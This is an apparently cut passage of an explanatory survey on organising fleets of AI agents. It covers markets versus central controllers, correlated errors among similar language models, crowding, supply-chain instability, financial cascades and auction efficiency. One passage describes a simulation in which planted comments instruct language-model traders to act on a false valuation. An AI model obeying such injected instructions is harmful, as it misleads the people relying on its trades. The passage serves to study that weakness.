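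Weitzman compared setting a price with setting a quantity, not central control with free trade between agents. The $1 fee on the document-search service is a price, and the limit of ten requests per agent is a quota. An auction of four slots mixes the two. The total quantity is fixed, but the agents compete for the slots, so the uncertainty is in the price.

### An energy market with several kinds of spread

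*Harnessing Implicit Cooperation* (Salazar-Peña, Tabares and González-Mancera, 2026) simulated a market in which both prices and quantities could move. Eight agents ran sites such as a hospital, a shopping mall and a solar farm, each with a battery. In every hour of a simulated day, they could trade electricity with each other at a price halfway between the buyer's bid and the seller's ask, or with the utility, which paid less and charged more.

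The agents used this market in every version of the experiment, so the experiment compares ways of training bidders, not a market with a planner. In the central version, one neural network had information about the whole system and chose every agent's actions. In the hybrid version, a network with full information guided the agents during training, but each agent then acted on its own observations. In the fully decentralised version, each agent learned only from its own experience and from public signals, such as the last price and grid congestion. The rewards included a bonus for keeping the whole system healthy, which rival companies might not build into their own agents.

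The table compares the best learning method for each kind of training. Grid balance is the surplus or shortage of local electricity, and zero is ideal.

| | Central | Hybrid | Decentralised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Social welfare", mean | $33,023 | $21,210 | $44,545 |
| "Social welfare", standard deviation | $21,893 | – | $36,472 |
| Price, mean (simulation units) | 110.7 | 118.8 | 253.9 |
| Price, standard deviation | 56.1 | – | 174.2 |
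| Grid balance, mean (kWh) | −4.5 | +46.5 | −58.0 |
| Grid balance, standard deviation (kWh) | 57.4 | 93.5 | 39.1 |
| Local trades as a share of all trade | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The decentralised agents had the highest mean welfare and an extreme spread, from less than a dollar to many times the mean of a quiet hour. But Salazar-Peña and colleagues calculated welfare as price times quantity, which is turnover and rises when electricity gets more expensive, even if nobody is better off. They attribute the higher mean to scarcity prices rather than better allocation. The other figures support this explanation. Decentralised agents paid more than twice as much for power, bought more of it from the utility, and used only 9% of their flexible capacity, compared with 23% in the central version.

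The ranking changes for grid balance, where the decentralised agents varied least and the hybrid agents most. Several hybrid agents would discharge their batteries at once to meet the same shortage, which created a surplus. The decentralised agents nearly always ran short and never had a surplus. Their low variance is useful to a utility, which can plan for a steady shortage. But the central version had the smallest typical imbalance, counting both the average error and the variation around it. It was about 58 kWh, compared with 70 for the decentralised version and 104 for the hybrid.

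The decentralised version was therefore the most stable of the three in grid balance but the least stable in price. The size of its advantage in grid balance is unclear. According to the summary, its variance was 31% lower than the hybrid's, but in the detailed figures its standard deviation was 58% lower than the hybrid's and 32% lower than the central version's.

These standard deviations seem to measure variation between hours of the simulated day, since Salazar-Peña and colleagues used one fixed random seed throughout. They can't measure how much the results would vary if someone repeated the training.

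However, a good result with decentralised training may depend on the choice of learning method, which makes little difference with central training. In the experiment, the three methods earned mean rewards of 3,099, 3,140 and 3,144 with central training, but 2,743, 55 and 2,998 with decentralised training. The method that earned 55 did well under both other kinds of training. It rewards agents for keeping their actions partly random, and Salazar-Peña and colleagues suggest that when every agent did this with no shared guide, none of them could learn what to expect from the others.

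### Consistency without prices

Most experiments on how to organise language-model agents leave prices out. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. In independent teams, the agents worked alone and a program joined their answers without checking them. In centralised teams, an orchestrator assigned and checked the work. In decentralised teams, the agents debated with each other, and hybrid teams used both an orchestrator and debate. A 2026 revision covers 260 combinations of model, structure and benchmark, with the same tools and token budgets for each structure.

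| Structure | Mean success | Financial research | Planning in Minecraft | Error amplification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | 46.6% | 34.9% | 56.8% | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | about 55% | 17.0% | 17.2 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 63.1% | 28.2% | 4.4 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 60.9% | 33.2% | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 60.4% | 34.6% | 5.1 |

The single agent and the centralised team have almost identical overall means, but the team nearly doubled the success rate in finance and halved it in planning. Financial questions divide into parts that several agents can research at once. The planning tasks, which involve crafting objects in Minecraft, take a few steps in a fixed order, and the teams spent their tokens discussing those steps. An owner who compared only the overall means would miss a difference of nearly 30 points on each kind of task.

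The last column measures error amplification, which is too narrow to show that central checking makes a fleet much more consistent. Kim and colleagues estimated it from the agents' logs, using the extra work that coordination failures caused. Independent teams failed on 63% of tasks, compared with 53% for single agents, which is about 1.2 times as often, not 17 times. Once they accounted for other features of the teams, Kim and colleagues found that error amplification by itself had no clear effect on success.

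The study also measured how much results varied between tasks and models, not between repeated runs. Two of its six benchmarks had only 20 tasks for each combination, and the 95% confidence interval for a single success rate was typically about 20 points either way. A rule based on measured features of the task and team correctly identified the best structure for 87% of the combinations that Kim and colleagues held back to test it. But for three newer models on a web-browsing benchmark, it wrongly selected the hybrid every time.

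Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026) repeated their runs in *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*. They used a setting from 0 to 1 to control how much a coordinator delegates. At 0, the coordinator gives the whole task to a central planner that picks workers and reviews their results. At 1, it gives the task to a network of agents that decide for themselves whether to do the work, split it or pass it on. In between, the coordinator divides the task into pieces and randomly sends each one to the planner or the network, with a probability that depends on the setting. The pieces are small up to 0.5 and larger above it. The agents don't bid or pay at any setting.

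Peng and colleagues tested 15 settings, most of them three times. The two MMLU-Pro rows differ in the kind of problems the network had worked on beforehand.

| Benchmark | Fully central | Fully decentralised | Range of means for the 13 settings in between |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 21.7% | 95.3% | 74.7–88.7% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 61.9% | 48.1% | 56.3–66.7% |
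| MMLU-Pro, experience from BBH | 66.2% | 84.1% | 81.8–85.6% |
| MMLU-Pro, experience from MMLU-Pro | 70.5% | 64.3% | 58.6–84.8% |
| R-Bench-T (graduate-level questions) | 55.8% | 55.4% | 63.3–73.0% |
| SMFR (two-investor problems) | 24.3% | 4.2% | 29.5–41.1% |

An intermediate setting had the best mean in five of the six rows. This is weak evidence for compromise, because 13 of the 15 settings are intermediate and chance alone would put one of them first in about five rows out of six. The last two rows are better evidence, because every intermediate setting there beat both extremes. But even that result may have little to do with mixing central and decentralised control, since only the intermediate settings divide the task before the agents start. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of dividing the task from the rest.

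Runs with large pieces varied more than runs with small ones, with 1.1 to 4.0 times the variance across the six rows. Peng and colleagues suggest that a larger piece leaves the agents more choices, so small early differences can grow more. The pattern is plausible but fragile. The ratio of 4.0 comes from SMFR, where one setting scored anywhere from 9% to 42% in its three runs. Without that setting, the published ranges give a ratio of about 0.9, so small pieces would have no advantage there. The fully decentralised setting in the fourth row varied just as much, with a mean of 64.3% from one run at about 46% and another at about 82%.

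### How instability grows along a chain

In most of these experiments, agents work on a task and then stop. But when each agent's decision becomes the next agent's input, small differences between runs can grow. The beer game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s, has a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player decides how much to order from the next one up the chain. Goods take about two weeks to arrive, only the retailer sees what customers want, and spare stock and unfilled orders cost money.

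Human players tend to overreact, so a small rise in customer demand becomes a larger rise in the retailer's orders and a huge one in orders to the factory. Economists call this the bullwhip effect. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) reports that language models also overreact, although their orders varied much less than those of human players.

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026), Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues measured how much the outcome changes when the same agents play again. They put a language model in each role and ran the 25-week game 30 times per model, with the same customer demand every time.

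| Model | Mean cost | Highest cost in 30 runs | Standard deviation | Standard deviation as share of mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 1,772 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 2,103 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 406 | 26% |

GPT-5 mini's mean cost was 33% below the student teams' mean, but its worst run cost more than twice its own mean and more than the student mean. Qwen-3 had both the lowest mean cost and the smallest spread, so a company doesn't always have to choose between low average cost and consistent results.

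Long and colleagues call this run-to-run instability "agent bullwhip" when it grows along the chain or over time. For a given week, they compare how much the orders of neighbouring players vary between runs:

amplification = variance of this player's orders / variance of orders from the player below.

A value above 1 means the instability grows at that step. If the variance doubles at each of the three steps from retailer to factory, the factory's orders have eight times the variance of the retailer's. With Qwen-3, the retailer's orders hardly differed between runs, while those of the distributor and factory differed widely, and more so in later weeks. An unusual order leaves a player with too much or too little stock, which affects its next decision.

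Runs still varied about as much even when Long and colleagues used voting, a common remedy for randomness in the model's word choice. They had the model answer 10 or 100 times before each order and used the most common answer. Voting can remove occasional mistakes, but it can't correct a model that usually overreacts to unfilled orders or fails to account for goods already on their way.

A spending limit worked better. Each agent got a fixed budget and couldn't order more than it could pay for, which stopped the largest panic orders. Mean cost fell by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. For Llama, the spread fell from 46% of the mean to 37% in this comparison. The limit restricts quantities directly, like one of Weitzman's quotas. The agents never bargained over prices. Adding prices might not have steadied their orders, since earlier supply-chain research lists price swings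 among the causes of the ordinary bullwhip effect.

Sharing information centrally also helped, even when the agents kept making their own decisions. When an orchestrator told every agent what customers had ordered that week, mean costs fell by 18% for GPT-5 mini, 25% for Llama and 7% for Qwen-3. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of volatility made the more advanced models do worse than with the current figure alone.

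Long and colleagues improved reliability most by training the agents on the cost of the whole supply chain, which taught them to avoid orders that caused problems for suppliers further up. A company that owns every stage can collect those costs, but separate companies would have to share them, and a supplier that reveals its costs weakens its position in later price negotiations.

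## Correlated agents and rare large losses

A large fleet is usually more predictable than a single agent because individual errors partly cancel, as when one coding agent asks for too much computing time and another asks for too little. But errors can't cancel if all the agents make the same mistake at the same time, which is more likely when they run on the same model or read the same news. Such a fleet can work smoothly for months and then fail all at once, even though no agent has broken down and none are colluding.

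### Why more agents don't remove a shared error

Suppose *N* agents estimate the same quantity, and each agent's error has variance σ². Let ρ be the correlation between any two agents' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always match. The variance of the total error has *N* terms of σ², one for each agent, and *N*(*N* − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each agent paired with each other agent. Dividing by *N*² gives

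variance of the mean = (1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ².

Adding agents shrinks the first term towards zero but leaves the second unchanged. If ρ is 0.1, the average of ten agents has 19% of a single agent's variance, the average of 100 has 10.9%, and the average of a million still has 10%, about the same as the average of ten independent agents.

A shared error does the most damage when the fleet reaches a limit. Suppose 100 agents each use a service with probability 0.5, and the service can handle 60 at a time. The table compares independent choices with choices whose pairwise correlation is 0.1, assuming a roughly bell-shaped distribution.

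| | Independent | Correlation of 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean number of users | 50 | 50 |
| Standard deviation | 5 | 16.5 |
| Chance of overload | 2% | 26% |
| Chance of overload with 1,000 agents and room for 600 | almost 0 | 26% |
| Capacity that 100 agents need for a 2% chance of overload | 60 | about 84 |

An owner who looked only at average use would see no difference between the two fleets. Growing the fleet and the service together makes independent agents safer, but not correlated ones.

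The correlation alone doesn't determine the risk, either. Suppose that a news item raises every agent's chance of using the service to 66% on half of all days and lowers it to 34% on the other half. The pairwise correlation is again 0.1, but the service is now overloaded on 44% of days. Correlation measured on ordinary days may also be misleading if the agents act alike only in an emergency.

### How alike language models are

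In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) measured this correlation in trading decisions. They gave seven language models 64 scenarios that varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, the price trend, volatility and analysts' views. For each model, they averaged five answers per scenario and subtracted the part of the trade that the price gap explained. The remainder had a variance of 0.021 for a single model. Averaging across models could reduce this only to 0.010, so even an unlimited number of models would reduce the variance only about as much as two independent ones.

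The remainders correlated more strongly between more capable models, whether Ross and colleagues measured capability by exam questions or by users' preferences. Having the same developer made no significant difference to the correlation. A company that buys from several developers to spread its risk may therefore get less protection than it expects.

However, this evidence is weaker than it seems. Seven models make only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the pairs aren't independent observations. The remainder isn't necessarily an error, because all the models saw the same trends and analysts' views, and sensible responses to those would also be correlated. Averaging five answers also removes some of the randomness that would make individual decisions differ.

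Ross and colleagues then simulated a market for one asset, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. They started with traders that bought and sold at random. The more of these they replaced with language models from one of three families, the closer the price stayed to the true value. The language models still acted alike, but this helped keep the price accurate because they were usually right.

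In another version, every agent received eight comments each round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30% too high. When the true value rose to 120, the agents concluded that it was below 100, so they sold when they should have bought. When only language models traded, the average gap between price and true value was five to seven times as large as with random traders. The share of trades that moved the price in the right direction fell from 100% to between 42% and 68%, depending on the model.

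The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower value, so this is partly a test of whether models follow bad instructions. Ross and colleagues ran each condition only five times with sound information and three times with the comments. They used one model family per market, so the simulation can't show whether a mixture of families would have been safer. The same fleet can do better than random traders in one information environment and much worse in another, and an average over ordinary days would hide this difference.

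### Crowding at a bar, on a road and at a server

Agents can interfere with each other even if they don't trade. In the El Farol bar problem, people decide separately whether to visit a bar that is pleasant only if it isn't too full. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, gave language models a version in which four agents repeatedly chose whether to use a resource with room for two. Larger models overloaded it in 72.5% of rounds and smaller models in 53.8%, whereas agents deciding by coin toss would overload it in 31.25%.

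Mori and Johnson suggest that more capable models reason alike and so move together, but overloads can also happen because every agent uses the resource too often. The agents earned a point for using the resource when there was room and for staying away when there wasn't. With these rewards, there is an equilibrium in which each agent independently uses the resource about 65% of the time. This overloads it in 57% of rounds, which is close to the smaller models' rate. Independent agents that used the resource 74% of the time would match the larger models' overload rate.

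In a related test, three agents told to be optimistic shared a resource with room for one. They overloaded it in 89% of rounds because each asked for it nearly all the time, even though the correlations between their choices were low. The study had only three or four agents in each of its 43 runs, and the runs with large and small models differed in other ways, such as the personalities assigned to the agents. It is therefore better evidence of excessive demand than of correlation. The two problems need different remedies, since a fee can discourage agents from asking too often but may not stop similar agents from making the same choice.

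Individual results were also very unequal. About a quarter of the agents rarely asked for the resource, and on average their longest wait for it was 73.5 rounds. In a fleet that serves many people, some users would get almost nothing, even in rounds when the system as a whole wasn't overloaded.

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), fifty GPT-5.4 mini agents chose between two identical roads each day. Every agent had to travel, so excessive demand can't explain the results. A road's travel time was 20 minutes plus 80 minutes multiplied by the share of agents using it, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip. The experiment varied the daily message.

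| Message to every agent | Mean travel time |
| --- | --- |
| None | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 minutes |
| Which road was less crowded yesterday | 64 minutes |
| The same tip, with a warning that others may follow it | 95 minutes |

Without a message, almost every agent changed roads each day, so the crowd moved from one road to the other. With the warning, about 96% of agents stayed on the crowded road because they expected everyone else to leave it. On a day with 47 agents on one road and three on the other, an agent on the crowded road could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by being the only one to switch. The agents saw their own recent travel times, yet all ten groups kept this pattern for the full 100 days.

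Twelve groups of people playing the same game stayed close to an even split, with or without the warning. Some people usually followed the tip and others usually avoided it. By contrast, 98 of 100 GPT agents followed it less than a tenth of the time once they had the warning.

However, the result depends on the model. The warning added only about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 minutes for Gemini 3.5 Flash. When GPT-5.4 mini reasoned before choosing, the mean travel time with the warning was 70 to 75 minutes. But at its default reasoning setting, GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, got stuck even without the warning. All the agents had instructions to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged this behaviour.

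When 15 GPT agents shared the roads with five people, the people learned to take the empty road. The people averaged 44 minutes and the agents averaged 80. The overall mean of 71 minutes was better than the mean for a group of agents only, but anyone who let an agent choose for them would have been much worse off than someone who chose for themselves.

In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari found that news of increased capacity can also cause crowding. Nine agents each had one job left and one round to finish it. Server A had just recovered from a failure and could do six jobs, while server B could do two. The status report still listed A as down, but every agent also saw a record of a job that A had just completed. Sending seven agents to A and two to B would finish eight jobs.

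Of the five models tested, four sent nearly all their agents to server A, left B idle and finished about six jobs. The fifth, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, sent too many agents to B, the smaller server, and finished 4.9 jobs. If each agent had independently chosen A with probability 0.74, the group would have finished 7.4 jobs on average. Claude Haiku 5.5 still sent every agent to A when the agents were told how many others were still waiting.

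The loss disappeared when the group had only six jobs left or an extra round to finish them, because A could then do all the jobs. But when A could do only three jobs, showing GPT-6 Luna the record reduced the number of jobs finished from 4.7 to 3.8. The agents correctly believed that A was working, but the group would have done better if fewer of them had known.

### Giving agents different inputs

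If agents crowd together because they receive the same input, giving them different inputs may spread them out. In the server experiment, the researchers added a number to each agent's prompt without saying what it was for. In some groups all nine agents saw the same number, and in others each saw a different one. The table gives the mean number of jobs finished out of a possible eight.

| Model | No number | Same number for the group | Different numbers |
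| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

For Sol, 160 of 216 requests went to A with shared numbers and 158 with different numbers. With shared numbers, groups either went entirely to A or leaned heavily towards B, while with different numbers each group split between the servers. As in the capacity example, the difference was in how correlated the choices were, not in the average choice.

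The remedy did little or nothing for the other two models, so an owner would have to test it on its own fleet. Explicit instructions worked better, but only when they covered every agent. Sol and Haiku finished 7.46 jobs when low-numbered agents were told to use B and all others to use A. When the instruction covered only the low-numbered agents, Luna's result fell from 6.25 to 5.25 because many of the other agents also chose B.

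Giving agents different messages also shortened trips on the roads. The average trip took 65 minutes when five of the 20 agents received the tip and the warning and the rest received yesterday's travel times. It took 71 minutes when all 20 received the travel times and 95 minutes when all 20 received the tip and the warning. The agents that avoided the less crowded road offset those that rushed to it.

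Using different models is another way to vary agents' behaviour, but Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, found that it can make overload worse. Seven agents, which ran on six small, older models and adapted their behaviour over time, caused more overload than a simple baseline when the resource had room for fewer than half of them, and less when it had room for more than half. In the baseline, each agent chose at random with exactly the right probability for the available capacity. Sharing a model would not by itself make a fleet behave this way, so the comparison mainly shows that well-chosen random behaviour is hard to beat when capacity is scarce.

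None of these experiments used prices. A posted price might not separate identical agents, since a change that makes one switch could make them all switch. An auction could separate them, because if nine agents submit the same bid for six places on A, the auctioneer has to break the tie, and the three losers can move to B. A controller can assign seven agents to A and two to B and finish all eight jobs, which is more than random numbers can achieve on average. Crowding is mainly a risk when agents choose for themselves and nothing breaks the ties between them.

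### How losses spread through a market

An overloaded server harms only the agents trying to use it, and the harm ends when they stop. In a financial market, however, one trader's losses can force a sale that causes losses for others. The flash crash of 2010 briefly erased nearly $1 trillion of market value, according to Ross and colleagues. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) describes the crash as one in which traders responded correctly to the information they had but together amplified a shock that none of them had caused alone.

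Such losses can grow through a run. Suppose an investment fund has 100 shares worth $1 each. Any investor can redeem a share for $1 today, but the fund has to sell assets worth $1.20 to raise that dollar quickly. The remaining assets then grow by 10%, and the investors who waited divide them.

| Shares redeemed | Paid for each redeemed share | Later value of each remaining share |
| --- | --- | --- |
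| 0 | $1.00 | $1.10 |
| 20 | $1.00 | $1.05 |
| 40 | $1.00 | $0.95 |
| 60 | $1.00 | $0.77 |

An investor does better by waiting if no more than 31 others redeem, and by redeeming if more do. Everyone waiting and everyone redeeming are both equilibria, so a healthy fund can fail just because its investors expect a run.

In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2025) tested 30 AI investors in a game of this kind. Some used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action by trial and error, and others were language models. Their later account, *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), reports that all the Q-learning investors redeemed even when the fund's prospects were good enough for it to survive a full run.

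The Q-learning agents ran far more often on funds that held risky debt than on funds that held shares, even when the funds had the same prospects. The cause was the risk of default, which could leave investors who waited with nothing. Agents learned from each default that waiting was bad. Once an agent always redeemed, it could not discover that waiting usually paid more.

The language models never redeemed when prospects were strong. At intermediate levels, where both outcomes are equilibria, some expected a run and others didn't, so their choices were hard to predict. Anand and colleagues then gave each model its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the fund's prospects, and the models' decisions became more alike.

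Different numbers had the opposite effect on Sol and Gemini in the server experiment. Private numbers can help agents split up at a crowded server, where each does best by going where the others don't. In a run, each agent does best by doing what the others do, and private estimates of the fund's health give them a reason to choose one outcome. An owner therefore has to know which kind of problem its agents face before giving them different information.

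Forced sales work even without fear of a run. Suppose that every 1% fall in price triggers automatic sales that push it down by another *k*%. An initial fall of *s*% then grows to

*s* + *ks* + *k*²*s* + … = *s*/(1 − *k*).

If each 1% fall in price triggers sales that lower it by a further *k*%, an initial 4% fall becomes 8% when *k* is 0.5 and 20% when *k* is 0.8. If *k* is 1 or more, the fall continues until something else stops it. *k* rises as more agents follow the same selling rule, so a rule that protects one investor can harm all investors when many use it. In 1987, investors managed $60 billion to $90 billion of shares with formulas that sold when prices fell, and their selling deepened that October's crash.

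*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulated AI advisers that managed clients' investments and followed such rules. The worst 1% of five-day price falls caused by the agents were 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those caused by traditional automated advisers that had the same opinions but reviewed each client only once a month. Giving agents different selling thresholds, spreading their trades over several days and limiting their combined trading made these falls 63% smaller, with no measurable cost to clients. Spreading clients across more model providers changed the size of the falls by only 0.2%.

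Kohli's simulation limited the influence of agents' opinions, which may be why this result seems to contradict the concern about models that think alike. Opinions mostly moved money from one share to another, while the automatic rules sold everything at once. Opinions could also shift a portfolio only slightly from its fixed plan, whereas a rule could halve a client's holdings after a 15% loss. Diverse models might matter more if agents had greater freedom. The 63% comes from one researcher's simulation, but it is still a reason for owners to look for shared rules as well as shared models.

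Losses can also grow because the agents on the other side of the trade leave the market. Market makers continually offer to buy and sell, and earn the difference between the two prices. They can absorb a wave of sales as long as the expected losses don't exceed those earnings. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, 2026) shows in a mathematical model that market makers may all leave at once when the amount of money following the herd passes a threshold. They return only after that amount has fallen well below the threshold.

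Aldridge also shows why ordinary measures of risk can miss the danger. Suppose each period's price change is

change = β × direction of the last change + news,

where β is positive if agents follow the last change and negative if they trade against it. If β has the same size as the standard deviation of the news, a fall follows a fall 84% of the time in the herding market and 16% of the time in the other. Falls then last 6.3 periods on average in the first market and 1.2 in the second. But the distribution of changes in any single period is identical, so the two markets have the same standard deviation and the same chance of any given one-period loss.

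An owner whose cash reserves cover two bad hours would be much safer in the second market. Counting how often consecutive changes have the same direction would reveal this difference, which a table of hourly losses couldn't show. In this example, 27 observations are enough to identify the herding market with at least 95% confidence. If β is only a tenth as large, the same method needs about 2,700 observations.

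Real data show little sign of such strong herding from hour to hour. Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026) studied nearly two years of hourly prices for three cryptocurrencies in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*. Runs of hourly losses above 2% lasted only about 1.1 hours on average, slightly longer than if bad hours had been independent, and the direction of one hour's price change barely helped predict the next.

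In the same data, though, the three currencies fell by about 14%, 22% and 28% in one hour on 10 October 2025, the largest hourly fall for each. Spreading money across all three would have given little protection. The study doesn't show that AI agents caused the crash.

Aldridge and colleagues also trained three kinds of trading agent on these prices. Agents rewarded for following trends had the most frequent but shortest periods of loss, while those rewarded for rapid trading had the fewest but longest. Each agent trained separately, and its trades couldn't move the price, so the experiment couldn't produce a cascade. The team trained each set-up only once and judged the results by looking at graphs. For now, the mechanism by which AI traders could cause each other's losses has more support from theory and simulation than from observed markets.

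### When the controller fails

A controller can prevent agents from crowding together, but it can also give them all the same bad plan. Suppose each of 100 agents has its own planner, which fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, five or more agents fail on about 0.3% of days, and all 100 practically never fail together. If one controller plans for all of them and fails on 1% of days, an average of one agent still fails per day, but all 100 fail together about once every 100 days.

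Separate planners that use the same model may all fail on the same kind of task, which can bring their results closer to those of a central controller. A backup controller protects against an outage, but if it runs the same model as the first, it may make the same bad plan. The central controller's main advantage is that a human or another program can stop the whole fleet from one place, if somebody notices the problem.

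A wrong assignment can be hard to notice. As *OrchestraBench* (2026) points out, a controller that sends a task to the wrong agent may still get a plausible answer, and a test that scores only the final result won't identify the decision that caused the error. Unlike an outage, which is obvious within minutes, a wrong assignment could affect thousands of tasks before anyone checks them.

*Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) analysed failures in agent systems for research, coding, web browsing and document search. It traced their fragility mainly to the orchestrator, which lost track of the overall plan on long tasks, rather than to a lack of tools. But because these systems relied on an orchestrator, the analysis can't show whether they would have failed less often without one.

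*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a review of medical agents, cites an experiment called MedSentry that compared team structures. Teams with a shared pool of information were the most vulnerable to spreading errors, while decentralised teams contained them locally. This is only indirect evidence about central control and markets, because a shared pool isn't the same as a controller and decentralised teams don't necessarily use markets. Markets also have shared parts, so a faulty auctioneer can misallocate every task and a faulty checker can reward every bad answer.

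### Evidence that compares the risks

The closest comparison is the edge-cloud experiment by Lovén and colleagues, which tested a market of four brokers exchanging prices against a central scheduler on the same jobs. Under the heaviest load, the market and the four-process scheduler completed almost the same share of jobs, so neither was clearly safer when the system was overloaded.

Lovén and colleagues also tested breakdowns in the market by shutting down a broker, cutting the connection between sites and stopping workers. The market still completed at least 98.7% of jobs in every case. It could therefore keep working after losing one part, but the tests don't show what would happen if all four brokers shared an error, such as a wrong price formula. The tests also couldn't include language models that misread the same message, because the jobs involved no real AI work.

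Measuring how often such failures happen by chance would take many runs. If a market failed badly in 1% of runs and a controller in 2%, researchers would need about 2,300 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Deliberately introducing a fault, as Ross and colleagues did with false comments, takes far fewer runs. This can show how much damage the same fault does under each arrangement, but an owner would still have to estimate how often the fault occurs.

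## Strategic bidding and the efficiency of auctions

Agents can also lower a fleet's welfare by bidding in their owners' interests, even when nothing goes wrong or breaks down. Suppose two companies' agents compete for a task in a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid. The first agent would create $10 of value and bids $6, while the second would create $7 and bids $6.50. The second agent wins, so welfare is 70% of the best possible. Shading, or bidding below value, can therefore misallocate a task, but these bids aren't an equilibrium, because the first agent could bid $6.51 and make a profit of $3.49.

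Shading does not reduce welfare if all agents shade their bids by the same proportion. If two agents with values of $10 and $7 both bid 60% of their values, the bids are $6 and $4.20, and the agent with the higher value still wins. Only the payment changes, and payments cancel out when welfare is added up.

In equilibrium, agents shade their bids by the same rule if their values come from the same distribution. Suppose each of two agents has a value equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $10, and neither knows the other's. If the rival bids half its value, an agent with value *v* that bids *b* wins with probability *b*/5 and expects a profit of (*v* − *b*) × *b*/5. That profit is highest when *b* = *v*/2, so both agents bid half their value, and the one with the higher value always wins. With *n* such agents, each bids (*n* − 1)/*n* of its value, or 90% when there are ten.

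Efficiency losses appear when the agents are known to differ. Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2016), in *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions*, discuss an example from the economist William Vickrey, in which one agent's value lies between $0 and $10 and the other's between $0 and $20. The stronger agent faces weaker competition, so it bids further below its value. With a value of $10, it bids $4.31 and loses to a weaker agent that has a value of $8 and bids $4.65. In this equilibrium the agent with the lower value wins one auction in twelve, but average welfare is about 98% of the best possible.

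### The worst case

A bound on the price of anarchy shows how large such losses can be without anyone having to work out the equilibrium. In equilibrium, a first-price auction achieves at least half the best possible welfare. Suppose the agent with the highest value for the item values it at $10. It could always bid $5. If that bid would win, the agent would make a profit of $5, so its equilibrium profit must be at least $5. If that bid would lose, another agent is already bidding $5 or more, so the price is at least $5. Welfare is the agents' profits plus the price, so it is at least $5 in both cases. The same reasoning works on average when agents don't know each other's values.

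A better choice of alternative bid raises the guarantee from a half to 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%. This holds for any distribution of values, including ones in which the agents' values rise and fall together. Jin and Lu (2022), in *First Price Auction is 1-1/e^2 Efficient*, proved that the exact limit for independent values is 1 − 1/*e*², or about 86.5%.

The worst case has one agent with a fixed high value and many weaker rivals. Each rival rarely wins, but together they win often enough to cause the loss. A milder version has two agents, one that always values the item at $10 and a rival that values it at anything from $0 to $10. In one equilibrium, the first agent picks its bid at random between $5 and $7.50, so that its rival can't reliably bid just above it. A rival that values the item at $7.50 bids $6.67 and wins 55% of the time. Averaged over the rival's possible values, the loss is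 about 4%.

### Payments that reward honesty

A second-price auction removes the reason to shade bids, because an agent's bid determines whether it wins but not the price it pays. Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payments extend this rule to several goods at once. The auctioneer chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value, and each winner pays the value that the others lose because of it. Suppose agent A needs a model slot and a test machine together and values the pair at $10. Agent B wants only the slot, at $4, and agent C wants only the machine, at $5. A wins both and pays $9, the value that B and C would otherwise have had, and any bid above $9 would have won at the same price.

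The rule is vulnerable to collusion. If B and C each bid $10, their bids total $20 and beat A's. B then pays nothing, because the most the other bidders could get, going by their bids, is $10 with or without B. C pays nothing for the same reason. Welfare falls from $10 to $9, and the auctioneer's income falls from $9 to zero.

VCG also requires agents to value combinations of goods, and 20 goods have over a million combinations. Selling each good in its own first-price auction is much simpler. Roughgarden and colleagues show that this guarantees 63% of the best welfare if each extra good is worth less to an agent the more goods it already has. The condition fails when goods are useful only together, such as a slot and a test machine.

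Another drawback is that bidders have to trust the auctioneer. *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (2023) describes a second-price auction with bids of $10 and $5. After seeing the $10 bid, the auctioneer can invent a bid of $9 and collect $9 instead of $5, and the winner can't tell. *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions* (2021) notes that bidders who even suspect an auction is rigged may bid differently or stay away.

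As *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026) explains, the economists Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li proved that no sealed-bid auction for a single good can at once maximise revenue, make honest bidding the best strategy, and leave the auctioneer with no profitable way to cheat undetected. In a first-price auction, honest bidding is not the best strategy. An ascending auction, in which the price rises until one bidder is left, has all three properties but can take many rounds.

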